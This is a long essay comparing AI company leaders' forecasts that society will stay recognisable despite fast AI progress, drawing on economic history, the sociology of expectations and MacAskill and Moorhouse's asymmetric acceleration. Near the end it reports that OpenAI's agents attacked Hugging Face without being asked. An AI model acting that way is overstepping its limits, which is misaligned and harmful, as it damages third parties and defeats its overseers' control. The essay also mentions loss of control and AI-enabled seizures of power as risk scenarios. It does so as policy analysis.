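Altman also writes that people can adapt "to almost anything". Mowshowitz answers that nobody adapts to a decapitation, and nobody can adapt their way into competing with something sufficiently more capable than they are. In earlier remarks that Fortune (2023) reported, Altman said people can adapt to any amount of labour-market change "in two generations", but that the speed of change might be different with AI. In December 2025, six months after *The Gentle Singularity*, he told the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon that he worried about the rate of change. He wanted people to have time to adapt and could imagine "us getting that wrong" (Fortune, 2025). This worry is sensible, and it means that whether the change is "manageable" depends partly on how quickly companies like his release their products.

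Amodei's bottlenecks limit how fast the technology arrives, while habituation only affects how the change feels afterward. Inertia is closer to a bottleneck, since people who keep their routines will adopt new tools late, but OpenAI doesn't say how late. Altman calls intelligence and energy the "fundamental limiters" on progress and says that with plenty of both, people could theoretically have anything else. He adds "good governance" as a condition, in brackets. If intelligence and energy were plentiful, governance could be the bottleneck in Amodei's sense.

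Altman's claim that society "adapts quickly" is also in tension with the idea that culture is slow and people cling to their routines. Both can be true of different parts of life, as somebody might learn a new app in a week and keep the same Sunday lunch for forty years. But then a forecaster has to say which parts of life will change quickly and which won't, and neither Altman nor OpenAI does.

### A social contract that changes over decades

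Altman gives a timescale for only one slow domain, the social contract, which is roughly the terms on which people work, get paid and support one another. He doubts that people will adopt a new one all at once, but expects the gradual changes to look big after "a few decades". If research ran ten times faster, three decades would produce as much of it as 300 years at the earlier pace.

Altman argues that a world that gets richer very quickly can seriously consider policies it never could before. The journalist Matt Yglesias wished Altman would say which ones. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, suggests a decent reason for not doing so: the new policies will force people to trade off things they hold sacred, and anyone who names a trade-off before it becomes unavoidable gets attacked without any benefit. OpenAI has since become more specific. According to EarlyTerms' *Intelligence Age*, a glossary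 page, a paper the company released in April 2026 proposes a public wealth fund, a 32-hour working week and automatic tripwires for the safety net, which are useful mainly if legislatures might not react in time.

Wealth explains why new policies would become possible. It doesn't explain why they would come slowly, and if anything it points the other way.

Altman's other statements also fit badly with gradual reform. In 2023 he said that very fast change would require a new socioeconomic contract and a different approach from governments. In *Three Observations* he warns that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", and that this may call for early intervention. eWeek's *Sam Altman* reports him saying in 2025 that the social contract will change significantly, especially if the transition is quick. If the transition is as fast as *The Gentle Singularity*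 suggests, governments don't have a few decades to change the contract. By March 2026, Altman didn't think anyone knew what to do about labour and capital (Fortune, 2026).

*Three Observations* and the November statement both say that society and technology "co-evolve". Altman gives this as one reason why OpenAI releases products early and often. Frequent releases make each change smaller and give people a chance to object while the stakes are still low. But they don't reduce the total amount of change, and a parliament that needs two years to pass a law won't pass it sooner because new models arrive every month. If society does co-evolve with AI, it also isn't changing at its usual pace.

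### The Industrial Revolution took two generations

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman writes that "if history is any guide", people will find new things to do and to want, and will "assimilate new tools quickly". His example is job change after the Industrial Revolution. He is right about the eventual outcome, since British workers moved into occupations that hardly existed in 1750 and their descendants became far richer, but his claim that people adapt quickly is questionable.

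The economic historian Robert Allen compared British output with wages in a 2009 paper on what he called "Engels' pause". Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by about 46%, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by about 12%. Profits grew much faster than wages, and pay began to keep up with output only around the middle of the 19th century. Charles Feinstein had estimated in 1998 that the living standards of an average working-class family improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark's estimates of wage growth are higher, so historians still argue about the length of the delay.

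These are averages, and some trades did much worse. Handloom weavers prospered while machines spun the yarn and people still wove it, but their weekly pay fell by more than half between about 1805 and the 1830s as the trade became overcrowded and power looms spread. A weaver who was 25 in 1805 would have been 60 in 1840, so the recovery came too late for him.

Sixty years is about two generations, the figure Altman gave in 2023, so the precedent supports his older, more careful statement. It doesn't show how long the delay would last this time. If adjustment speeds up along with the technology, a revolution ten times faster would bring six bad years. If adjustment depends on older workers retiring while younger ones learn new trades, it would still take decades, and faster technology would disrupt more people mid-career. I think the second is more likely for at least some occupations, and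 Altman's remarks somewhat support this. In an August 2025 interview reported by Fortune (2025), he said that he expects some classes of jobs to "totally go away" and that young people are the best at adapting.

In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman imagines a lamplighter seeing today's prosperity and finding it unimaginable. The lamplighter judges the outcome without having lived through the transition. Chris McKay, who otherwise admires the essay, notes in *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age* that unimaginable prosperity already existed around the lamplighter in his own day, but he had no access to it.

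Mowshowitz's deeper objection to the precedent is that earlier machines were tools that let people do more, whereas a superintelligent AI could do the new jobs as well as the old ones. Altman answers that people are hard-wired to care about other people and don't care much about machines. Mowshowitz partly agrees, noting that people still want chess games between two humans even though AI plays far better. Both therefore accept that some work will need a person, but how much of an economy that work can support is an open question. In eWeek's 2026 article *Sam Altman Pushes Back on AI ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ Predictions*, Altman says that dealing with people takes up a huge amount of his time and that he can't imagine handing it to an AI soon, though a chief executive's working day is a poor guide to anyone else's.

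### Which of these claims could fail?

Altman's claim about families and lakes fails the fourth test because no event short of extinction would count against it. His use of "manageable" is only slightly easier to test. He offers habituation as a mechanism but gives no rate, and he has already allowed for "very hard parts like whole classes of jobs going away", so he could count almost any amount of hardship as an exception.

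Altman's forecast that the social contract will change gradually is loose, but it would be proved wrong if a country replaced wages with a universal income within three years of the technology's arrival. The forecast does badly on the first test because Altman's mechanism doesn't explain why the change would be slow, and on the third because his own remarks about speed imply pressure for quick reform.

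OpenAI's claim about daily life comes closest to passing. Its mechanism, inertia, belongs to the right domain, and it gives a period, "the next few years". Time-use surveys could test it. If hours of paid work or time spent with other people changed sharply by 2028, OpenAI would have been wrong about inertia. Two qualifications make the claim harder to refute, though. OpenAI writes that life will *feel* constant, which time diaries can't refute, and it allows that the economic transition "may be very difficult in some ways". On feedback, it concedes in a passage on regulation that superintelligence might arrive too fast for society to adapt in the normal way, but it doesn't explain how daily life would stay constant if that happened.

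### Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Suleyman

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses Altman's historical example but draws a less reassuring conclusion. In an interview reported by Crouse (2025) in *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*, he said AI will be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster". On his company's podcast that December, *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis*, he said it would probably unfold over a decade and not a century. Ten times the change in a tenth of the time is a hundred times as much change per year. The Industrial Revolution changed where people lived, how they worked and who could vote, so his forecast implies that society will change quickly too. He wants institutions to keep up but doesn't say they will. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports his call for regulation "fleet-footed"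 enough to match the technology. This fits his 2022 advice against "moving fast and breaking things", which Perrigo (2025) recalls in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*.

Mark Zuckerberg's view is closer to Altman's. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, from July 2025, he calls AI a new era in some ways and a continuation of historical trends in others. He writes that 90% of people farmed to survive two hundred years ago, and that technology has steadily freed people for creativity, culture and relationships. He expects this to continue, with people spending less time in productivity software and more time creating and connecting. But a two-century trend doesn't show how fast life will change in the next ten years. Zuckerberg also says the rest of this decade will probably decide whether superintelligence empowers people or replaces "large swaths of society", but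 he doesn't discuss what legislatures or courts would do in that time.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) on the same day as OpenAI's November statement, and he too remarks that AI passed the Turing test "without any fanfare". He illustrates habituation with everyday complaints. People grumble about the office air conditioning, the queue at airport check-in and what to watch on their smart TV, though both the technology and the grumbling would have bewildered their ancestors. He writes that something similar is possible again "if we get this right", which for him includes choosing new "societal boundaries, norms and laws" and coordinating companies and governments to keep superintelligence under control. He says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to the problem of control.

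## Why an author might keep society recognizable

The heads of AI companies explain why AI will become powerful much better than they explain why life around it will stay familiar. But a writer can have good reasons to choose a familiar setting without a theory of slow social change. Amodei gives several reasons of his own, and critics suspect less flattering ones. Some reasons would apply to anyone describing a distant future, including people with no commercial interest in AI.

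### Amodei's reasons for his tone

Amodei opens *Machines of Loving Grace* by explaining why he and Anthropic had said so little about AI's benefits. He thinks market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas work on the risks can change the outcome. He also thinks AI companies that praise AI can look like propagandists, and he dislikes hearing their leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. Finally, he thinks talk of uploaded minds and space travel often sounds like a fantasy for a small subculture, which puts most people off.

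He then promises to avoid these pitfalls, so he now uses his reasons for staying silent as rules for his tone. None of them is a reason to expect society to change slowly.

Amodei objects to more than the tone of science fiction. He says the style brings in "unstated assumptions" about which future is desirable and how social questions will turn out. That's a good criticism, but it also applies to familiar settings. Someone who reads about Medicare in a passage on 150-year lifespans will probably assume that Congress and retirement have survived too, although Amodei never argues that they will. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, a close reading of Amodei's and Altman's 2024 essays, Barkett (2026) notes that Amodei objects to the packaging of radical futures, not their content. Amodei leaves out uploaded minds but includes doubled lifespans. Barkett doesn't take this as evidence of bad faith.

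Amodei is open about wanting to move his readers. He writes that fear is not enough and that people also need hope and something to rally around. He also says he means his predictions "earnestly and sincerely". He can be sincere and still want to persuade, since people often try hardest to persuade others of what they believe.

A simpler explanation is that Amodei may write in more detail about biology than about politics because he knows more about it. He says his section on work and meaning is short because he lacks clear answers, and he calls himself an informed amateur in development economics but claims professional experience in biology and neuroscience. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* attributes his emphasis to this background, which probably explains a lot of it.

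### How much change can people absorb?

Amodei's second footnote comes closest to a claim about how fast society can change. He expects a few readers to find his predictions tame, and answers that "tame is good from a societal perspective". He thinks people can handle only so much change at once, and that the pace he describes is probably close to the most society can absorb without extreme turbulence.

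"Tame is good" expresses Amodei's preference, which doesn't support the prediction that his pace of change falls just within society's limits. He worked out that pace from things like animal experiments and clinical trials. How fast lab animals grow doesn't depend on how much change people can handle, so it would be a lucky coincidence if the top speed of biology fell just below what society can bear.

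Public resistance could connect the pace of technology to politics and culture. People who have had enough change might refuse new treatments or elect governments that ban them, and Amodei counts such behaviour among his constraints from humans. But in that case, political and cultural turbulence would be slowing the technology.

His numbers also leave little room for error. If his main estimate is already close to the limit, the 1,000 years of progress he considers possible would go far past it, and he doesn't say what would happen to society then or how he located the limit. The footnote does make clear that he was describing a society changing very fast, on the edge of extreme turbulence, rather than one carrying on at its usual pace.

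### Reassuring the public and exciting investors

Critics have looked for motives that the authors don't state. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, treats Altman's June 2025 post as a well-timed answer to public worry about AI. Amodei had recently warned of 20% unemployment, and a Pew survey had found that only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts. On this reading, Altman makes superintelligence sound inevitable but gradual to make it easier for people to accept.

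The timing is weaker evidence for the newsletter's theory than it looks. Altman had been writing similar things since September 2024, so he didn't invent the message in response to Amodei's warning. He did extend it to the 2030s in the June post, which fits the theory, but that post was also longer and looked further ahead, which would explain the change as well.

Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) is harsher, and compares many of Altman's statements to "hustles" or "pitches". It summarizes his thesis as "AI is all upside", which is unfair because his post mentions the loss of whole classes of jobs.

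Someone considering a very large investment in AI wants to hear about enormous change, while a worried voter would rather hear that life will go on. An essay that describes fast technological progress in a familiar society can appeal to both. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar balance, in which stories about future AI both reduce uncertainty and add to it, to keep technologists, investors and the media interested.

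Barkett accepts that the 2024 essays may help maintain company valuations and manage the risk of regulation, but thinks this explanation is incomplete. He argues that such essays also create authority, because the author presents himself as entitled to speak about humanity's future. He finds the same rhetorical moves in Altman and Amodei, although their companies compete and have reasons to sound different, and concludes that their shared position as heads of AI companies helps produce the pattern. But he compares only two essays. To show that the position matters, he would also need essays by people who don't run AI companies.

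### OpenAI's two schools of thought

In its November 2025 statement, OpenAI connects the speed of change to policy more directly than any of the essays do. It describes two schools of thought about AI, and each leads to its own recommendations.

| Assumed pace | Can society adapt? | What OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|---|
| AI develops like earlier technologies, from the printing press to the internet | Yes, and ordinary policy tools should work | Very little new regulation for most developers, open-source models and almost all uses of current AI; no patchwork of rules across 50 states; work with the federal government against misuse |
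| Superintelligence develops and spreads at a speed never seen before | Perhaps not in the "normal way", and typical regulation may not do much either | Most of the same, plus close work with the executive branch and with agencies in several countries, especially on bioterrorism and self-improving AI |

Ordinary legislation plays a small part in both cases. If change is slow, society can manage without much of it, and if change is fast, legislation won't work. This conclusion suits a company that lawmakers might regulate. The two positions are still consistent, because the light-touch advice concerns AI at roughly its 2025 level and the rest concerns superintelligence. A government could sensibly leave chatbots alone while preparing for superintelligence.

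It is hard to know when to stop relying on normal adaptation. OpenAI expected AI to make more significant discoveries from 2028, little more than two years after its statement. If a law takes three years to draft, pass and enforce, a legislature that waits for proof that AI has outrun normal adaptation will get its law three years too late. Uncertainty about the pace is therefore a reason to start early on whatever takes longest. OpenAI recommends some preparation for either case but doesn't extend the argument to legislation. Its recommendations include regular reporting on AI's effects and a network of standards, monitoring and emergency teams like the one that developed around cybersecurity.

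The reasoning for the fast case also takes the pace of AI as given. If governments can slow AI, its pace depends partly on the policy they choose. A rule that makes a company show it can control a system before releasing it would force the company to wait for the regulator, as drug companies do, although rules that respond only after harm happens would struggle to keep up. OpenAI mentions that the world may have to decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches AI that can improve itself.

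OpenAI's expectation that daily life will feel "surprisingly constant" fits the first school and so supports light regulation. This gives the company a motive to say it, but doesn't show that the motive produced the belief. In the same statement, OpenAI calls the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic, which would be strange if it only wanted to soothe people. Barkett would reply that conceding a risk and then returning to optimism is a standard move in the genre. He may be right, but a sincere author who was both worried and hopeful would write the same way.

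### Strange customs put readers off

An author with nothing to promote may still keep society recognizable because readers tend to find utopias unappealing. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports that he surveyed several hundred people about descriptions of ideal societies. None of the descriptions averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale. He thinks utopias tend to sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because it is hard to describe many ways of life at once, and alien because readers miss things about their own lives that they can't easily name.

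Karnofsky's example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a planned community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, sport and study. Each sentence about this life sounds to him like an improvement, yet he pictures fake smiles. The community's customs repel him more than its working hours do. It raises children communally and treats personal thanks as taboo, which reminds him of *Brave New World*.

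Single improvements did much better in Karnofsky's survey. "No one goes hungry" and the absence of violent conflict each scored at least 4.5. In *Visualizing Utopia*, he therefore starts with the most conservative utopia he can think of, today's world without cancer. Amodei's picture of health is close to this, with nearly all cancer gone and the pension system still in place. Karnofsky's best-scoring full description let people live however they liked, and Altman similarly says that some people will plug in to computers while many others live much as they do now.

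The survey measured what people like, which is a poor guide to what will happen. Karnofsky thinks an accurate description of today's world could have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people 100 or even 50 years ago. If so, an accurate description of the future may also put readers off, and an author who wants to keep them has a reason to leave out the strangest parts.

Karnofsky also argues that people come to accept large changes because they live through them one step at a time. Somebody who experienced the last 300 years gradually might feel fine about a world that would horrify a visitor from 1700. A compressed century would make this acceptance harder because it leaves much less time between steps, and habits that people would have accepted over three generations might arrive within one term of office.

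A familiar setting also makes a story easier to follow. *The Jetsons*, an American cartoon that first aired in 1962, is set about a century later. George Jetson has a flying car and a robot maid, but he also has a boss who shouts at him, a wife who keeps house and a teenage daughter. If the writers had reinvented marriage and work as well, viewers would have had to work out how the family lived before they could laugh at a machine ruining breakfast.

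More than sixty years later, flying cars are still rare, while American households with a working husband and a full-time housewife have become far less common. As a forecast, the cartoon would have overestimated how fast technology would change and underestimated how fast society would. This is no criticism of its writers, who were making a comedy, but it shows that a familiar background is little evidence of what the future will be like.

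### What a forecast does for the forecaster

Sociologists who study expectations ask what people achieve by making forecasts, whether or not the forecasts come true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, call this looking at the future instead of looking into it. People use claims about the future to attract resources, coordinate and manage uncertainty, long before anyone can check the claims.

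Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argues that promises turn into requirements. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe how this happens. Somebody makes a vague promise about a technology, other people work out what the technology would have to do to fulfill it, and funders pay for a project with those goals. After several rounds, the gap between the promise and the technology may shrink, but sometimes expectations collapse.

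A forecast of very fast science can help make itself true by attracting money and researchers. But a forecast of calm politics may make calm less likely, because legislators who expect to have plenty of time will probably prepare less, and the technology will then be more disruptive when it arrives. This reasoning is speculative.

Borup and Konrad add that visions of the future often contain a script that assigns roles to people. In OpenAI's statement, national agencies coordinate, individual states don't interfere, and the public lives much as before. Most people can accept the public's role without thinking about it because they already live that way.

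This research also raises doubts about accuracy. In *Failed technology futures* (2000), Geels and Smit examined old predictions about how information technology would change traffic and transport, and identified seven common pitfalls. Brown and Michael connect their work to a general criticism of visions in which technology drives events while society only deals with the "impacts" and removes the "barriers". Such visions often fail because technology and society shape each other. The criticism applies to the split between fast technology and slow politics and culture, whatever a writer's motives for using it, although a study of failures can't show how often such visions succeed.

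### Telling belief, persuasion and habit apart

A company that sincerely expects society to stay recognizable should make decisions that would harm it if that belief were wrong. Internal plans would be especially useful evidence, because nobody writes them to reassure the public. If OpenAI's internal plans assumed stable working lives and slow legislatures through the 2030s, that would be good evidence that it believes what it publishes. Its later proposal for automatic tripwires in the safety net is weak evidence that it doesn't, since a society with decades to adjust would have little need for them.

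If authors keep society recognizable mainly to persuade readers, their forecasts should change with the audience. A company might tell investors that AI will replace most office work within three years, and in the same month tell voters that their jobs will change slowly. Drafts would also be evidence if they showed that an author expected social upheaval but cut it because it sounded alarming.

Asking authors is the easiest way to find out whether they kept society recognizable out of habit. Those who have thought about slow politics can say roughly when they expect the pension age to change, and why, but the rest will have to make up an answer. Comparing company heads with novelists and academics who have no stake in AI would also help. If the novelists and academics leave society just as familiar, the explanation is more likely to be habit, or the difficulty Karnofsky describes, than commercial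 interest.

Even clear proof that an author had a motive for making the forecast wouldn't show that it is wrong. Motive matters most when an author gives no reasons and readers have to rely on the author's word. Amodei gives his reasons for expecting fast biology, so readers can examine them directly. OpenAI gives much less support for its forecast that daily life will stay the same, so its interest in the answer deserves more weight. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* separates the question of Altman's motive from the question of whether he is right. It suggests that Altman may be trying to calm people down, but it is still sympathetic to the idea of a gentle transition because important technologies have often taken a long time to get from the laboratory to the market.

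## The speed gap as a danger: MacAskill and Moorhouse in 2025, Amodei in 2026

Some writers treat the difference in speed between technology and society as a warning rather than a reassurance. Will MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse are colleagues at Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Their paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts a century of technological progress in under ten years, much as Amodei does for biology. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to respond slowly, but not to stay as they are. They think slow institutions are dangerous because so much will happen to them before they can react.

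### The Cuban Missile Crisis in 31 hours

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about 7 months, and 30 newly independent states later form within a year.

In the compressed timeline, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, happens in late 1928. The real crisis lasted 13 days, but at ten times the speed it lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

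The president's brother Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide in 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one participant's opinion about a hypothetical, but the deadline he imagined is close to the length of the compressed crisis.

The danger comes from the things that don't speed up. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, if everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. A president who also thought ten times faster would experience those 20 minutes as more than three hours.

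### Awake for 100 minutes a day

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "asymmetric acceleration" for technology speeding up while human thought, conversation, learning and many institutional schedules do not. To show what this would be like, they reverse the thought experiment: the century keeps its normal length and its technology, but everybody is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day.

That figure is a tenth of a normal waking day, taken as 1,000 minutes (16 hours and 40 minutes). Over a century of about 36,500 days, a person would have 3.65 million waking minutes, the same as in an ordinary decade. The 13 days of the missile crisis would contain 1,300 waking minutes, or 21 hours and 40 minutes. Decision-makers would have the same amount of time to think in the 31-hour version if they slept as usual.

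MacAskill and Moorhouse use an example from the COVID pandemic to illustrate the problem with institutional schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest one cause may have been a rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings, which would explain about half the wait. If technology moved ten times faster, those 15 days would contain as much progress as 150 days do now.

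A notice period helps explain why institutions are slow, but a government can waive it in an emergency, so I think the speed of human thought is the more serious limit. AI could ease that limit by reading, summarizing and negotiating on people's behalf. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help a lot, but people would still have to understand the advice and decide what to do. Institutions also learn by trying a policy and watching the results for years, and AI advice can't fully replace that.

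### How a century of technology could fit into a decade

The forecast rests on the gap between the growth rates of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run it grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many equally capable AI researchers each year as the year before. That is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate.

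This growth matters little while AI does a small share of the world's research. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers combined, total research effort rises sharply. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely within two decades, and their fast decade would begin soon after that point, not in 2025.

More research effort doesn't bring a proportional increase in progress. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. To allow for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard formula from growth economics:

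growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

To make technology grow ten times faster at once, research effort must first rise about 21.5-fold. It must then grow by 40% a year to maintain that pace as ideas get harder to find. Including the initial jump, research effort rises about 620-fold over ten years, which is equivalent to nearly doubling every year.

Even their conservative scenario has far more growth than that. In it, training runs stop getting bigger and AI doesn't set off a self-sustaining cycle of improvements to its own software, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year. That is roughly a ten-million-fold increase over the decade, which the formula converts into more than 300 years of progress.

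But research needs experiments as well as thinking, and many experiments have to follow one another, as Amodei also points out. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a damaging version of this objection in a footnote, crediting the economist Phil Trammell. If AI researchers first take on the tasks they can do in parallel, the remaining tasks will increasingly involve waiting. Progress might then rise only with the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort would add the same amount of speed.

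In that model, ten million times the effort makes progress only about 13 times faster. Progress reaches that speed only at the end of the decade, so the average speedup is about sevenfold. The decade therefore brings roughly 70 years of progress instead of 300. The model also ignores that ideas get harder to find, which would lower the figure further. The authors concede that the case for a century in a decade then "no longer seems clear".

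They reply that overall progress depends on the average across all fields, not on the slowest one. Mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could supply a century's worth of advances even if medicine made no progress. AI could also learn more from existing data and design much better experiments.

The first reply is reasonable, but it changes what the forecast is about. Amodei's compressed 21st century consists largely of cures. The century that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe could contain few cures and a lot of software for surveillance, persuasion and cyberattacks, which would be enough to justify their warning. The warning also doesn't depend on an exact tenfold speedup, since the missile crisis would still last less than two days at seven times normal speed.

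### Decisions that can't wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people will have to make some decisions before superintelligence can help. They accept that people can leave some other hard problems to more capable future AI. For example, there is limited value in searching by hand for drugs that AI may soon find much faster.

A small group could take over a country or an AI company early, using AI that is capable but not yet superintelligent. Superintelligence developed later couldn't simply restore the balance of power, because the group would control it.

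Other opportunities may disappear while people wait. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement has been in force, almost unchanged, for nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives also usually stay in their posts for years, so whoever is in charge when progress speeds up may still be in charge during the most important part of it.

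Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will develop superintelligence first. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has no reason to share. This is a good argument for negotiating early, but it works only if the winner can't break its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very hard.

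MacAskill and Moorhouse also want governments to prepare to use AI themselves. Civil servants who handle sensitive work in the United States or Britain can't easily use the best models available to the public. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, because each advance may look modest.

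### Amodei's "rite of passage"

In four essays from 2026, Amodei keeps most of the hopes he set out in *Machines of Loving Grace* but asks for increasingly strong action on the risks.

| Subject | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Most diseases prevented or cured within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI | Most major diseases could be cured "in the next 5–10 years" |
| Drug approval | Compatible with a delay of about a year per drug | Regulators will be overwhelmed without reform |
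| Work | Comparative advantage keeps people in jobs for a while | The pace of AI may overwhelm comparative advantage |
| World politics | Democracies form a coalition and control the supply of chips | The same, with shared rules on AI's risks |
| Pace of AI | Democracies build powerful AI quickly | AI companies slow down, without letting China overtake |

In the first of these essays, *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January, Amodei calls the coming years a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He doubts that social and political systems are mature enough for the power they are about to get. He asks readers to imagine being a national security adviser when a country of 50 million geniuses appears around 2027, taking ten mental steps for every one that people take.

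Amodei lists five dangers. The first four are that AI might pursue goals of its own, that terrorists might use it to kill, that a dictator or company might use it to seize power, and that it might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth. The fifth, which is closest to the concern about asymmetric acceleration, is that so much new technology could arrive so quickly that its indirect effects destabilize the world.

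Amodei now describes his 2024 essay as the dream of a civilization that had "made it through to adulthood", which means it depicts life after the dangerous period. But the fast decade of biology and the dangerous period both begin when powerful AI arrives, so the governments that have to approve the new cures would be dealing with the five dangers at the same time.

In January, Amodei proposed that governments start with limited rules, because regulation can backfire and stronger measures would need stronger evidence. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him saying that "the right place to start" is with laws requiring AI companies to be open about their safety practices.

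Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for these remedies than for its warnings. Quartz describes it as partly a "positioning statement" by the head of a leading AI company. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the common suspicion that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position, because he takes opposing arguments seriously and admits where he could be wrong. Amodei's openness is a good reason to think he is sincere, though a sincere warning can still help his company.

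### Treebeard and the US Congress

By June, Amodei thought the time for limited rules had passed. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. Congress can take several years to act, he writes, and in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to powerful AI. He accepts that governments often have good reason to be slow, because they hold dangerous powers.

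Amodei proposes binding rules for AI, modelled on those for aircraft. Independent testers would check the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. He says the evidence has changed since he argued for transparency alone. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he says showed how serious a threat AI poses to cybersecurity.

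Amodei defends waiting for that evidence by arguing that laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have required pointless work while missing the main dangers. He says Anthropic has seen this problem in its own voluntary safety policies, where a fixed list of requirements can easily lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that hardly matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry more about acting too late. They think this will happen to anyone who waits for certainty, and that much of the preparation would waste little if it proved unnecessary. Amodei partly concedes the risk of delay when he says that policymakers' early actions may be at least a year behind AI.

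I think the answer depends on the type of law. A detailed list of tests would probably have aged badly. But before anyone knows exactly which risks will matter, a government can train staff, fund a testing agency and give it the power to demand tests.

Amodei wants stricter regulation of AI but faster approval of the medicines it helps create. Drug candidates typically spend 7 to 8 years in the American and European approval systems, and he thinks a flood of new candidates would "jam or overload" those systems. He wants agencies to set standards now for accepting AI simulations in place of some experiments. In 2024 he put more weight on the idea that highly effective drugs would need shorter trials.

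He has also become less confident that the labour market will adjust in time. His proposals include tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. These measures are meant partly to slow job losses.

But Amodei doesn't think politics has to stay slow. He ends by saying that "Treebeard and his forest are waking up", because clear evidence of AI's risks and a public backlash have made policymakers unusually willing to act. The comparison fits, since Tolkien's tree-creatures debate for three days and then wreck the enemy's fortress. Similarly, after decades of delay, most American states passed workmen's compensation laws within about ten years. If institutions move in bursts like this, their average speed is a poor guide to what they will do in a crisis.

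### "An extra year or two"

In September, Amodei (2026) also asked AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* calls for slower improvement in what AI models can do, though he says progress "will still seem fast". He gives two reasons. The first is that AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, which he thinks has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second is that in July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to.

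The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's warning that within 6 to 12 months, more powerful agents with similar faults could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to make AI follow human intentions more reliably.

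Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei still considers the 2023 open letter calling for a pause premature. The models were so simple then that studying their risks felt like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology.

Amodei proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He wants companies to start voluntarily because, as The Indian Express quotes him, "passing laws can take time".

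Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists what Amodei wants companies to do with the extra time, including running their operations more carefully, testing models and working out what happens inside them. Two years is a single term for Congress, so the plan would do more to help safety research catch up with AI than to help government do so.

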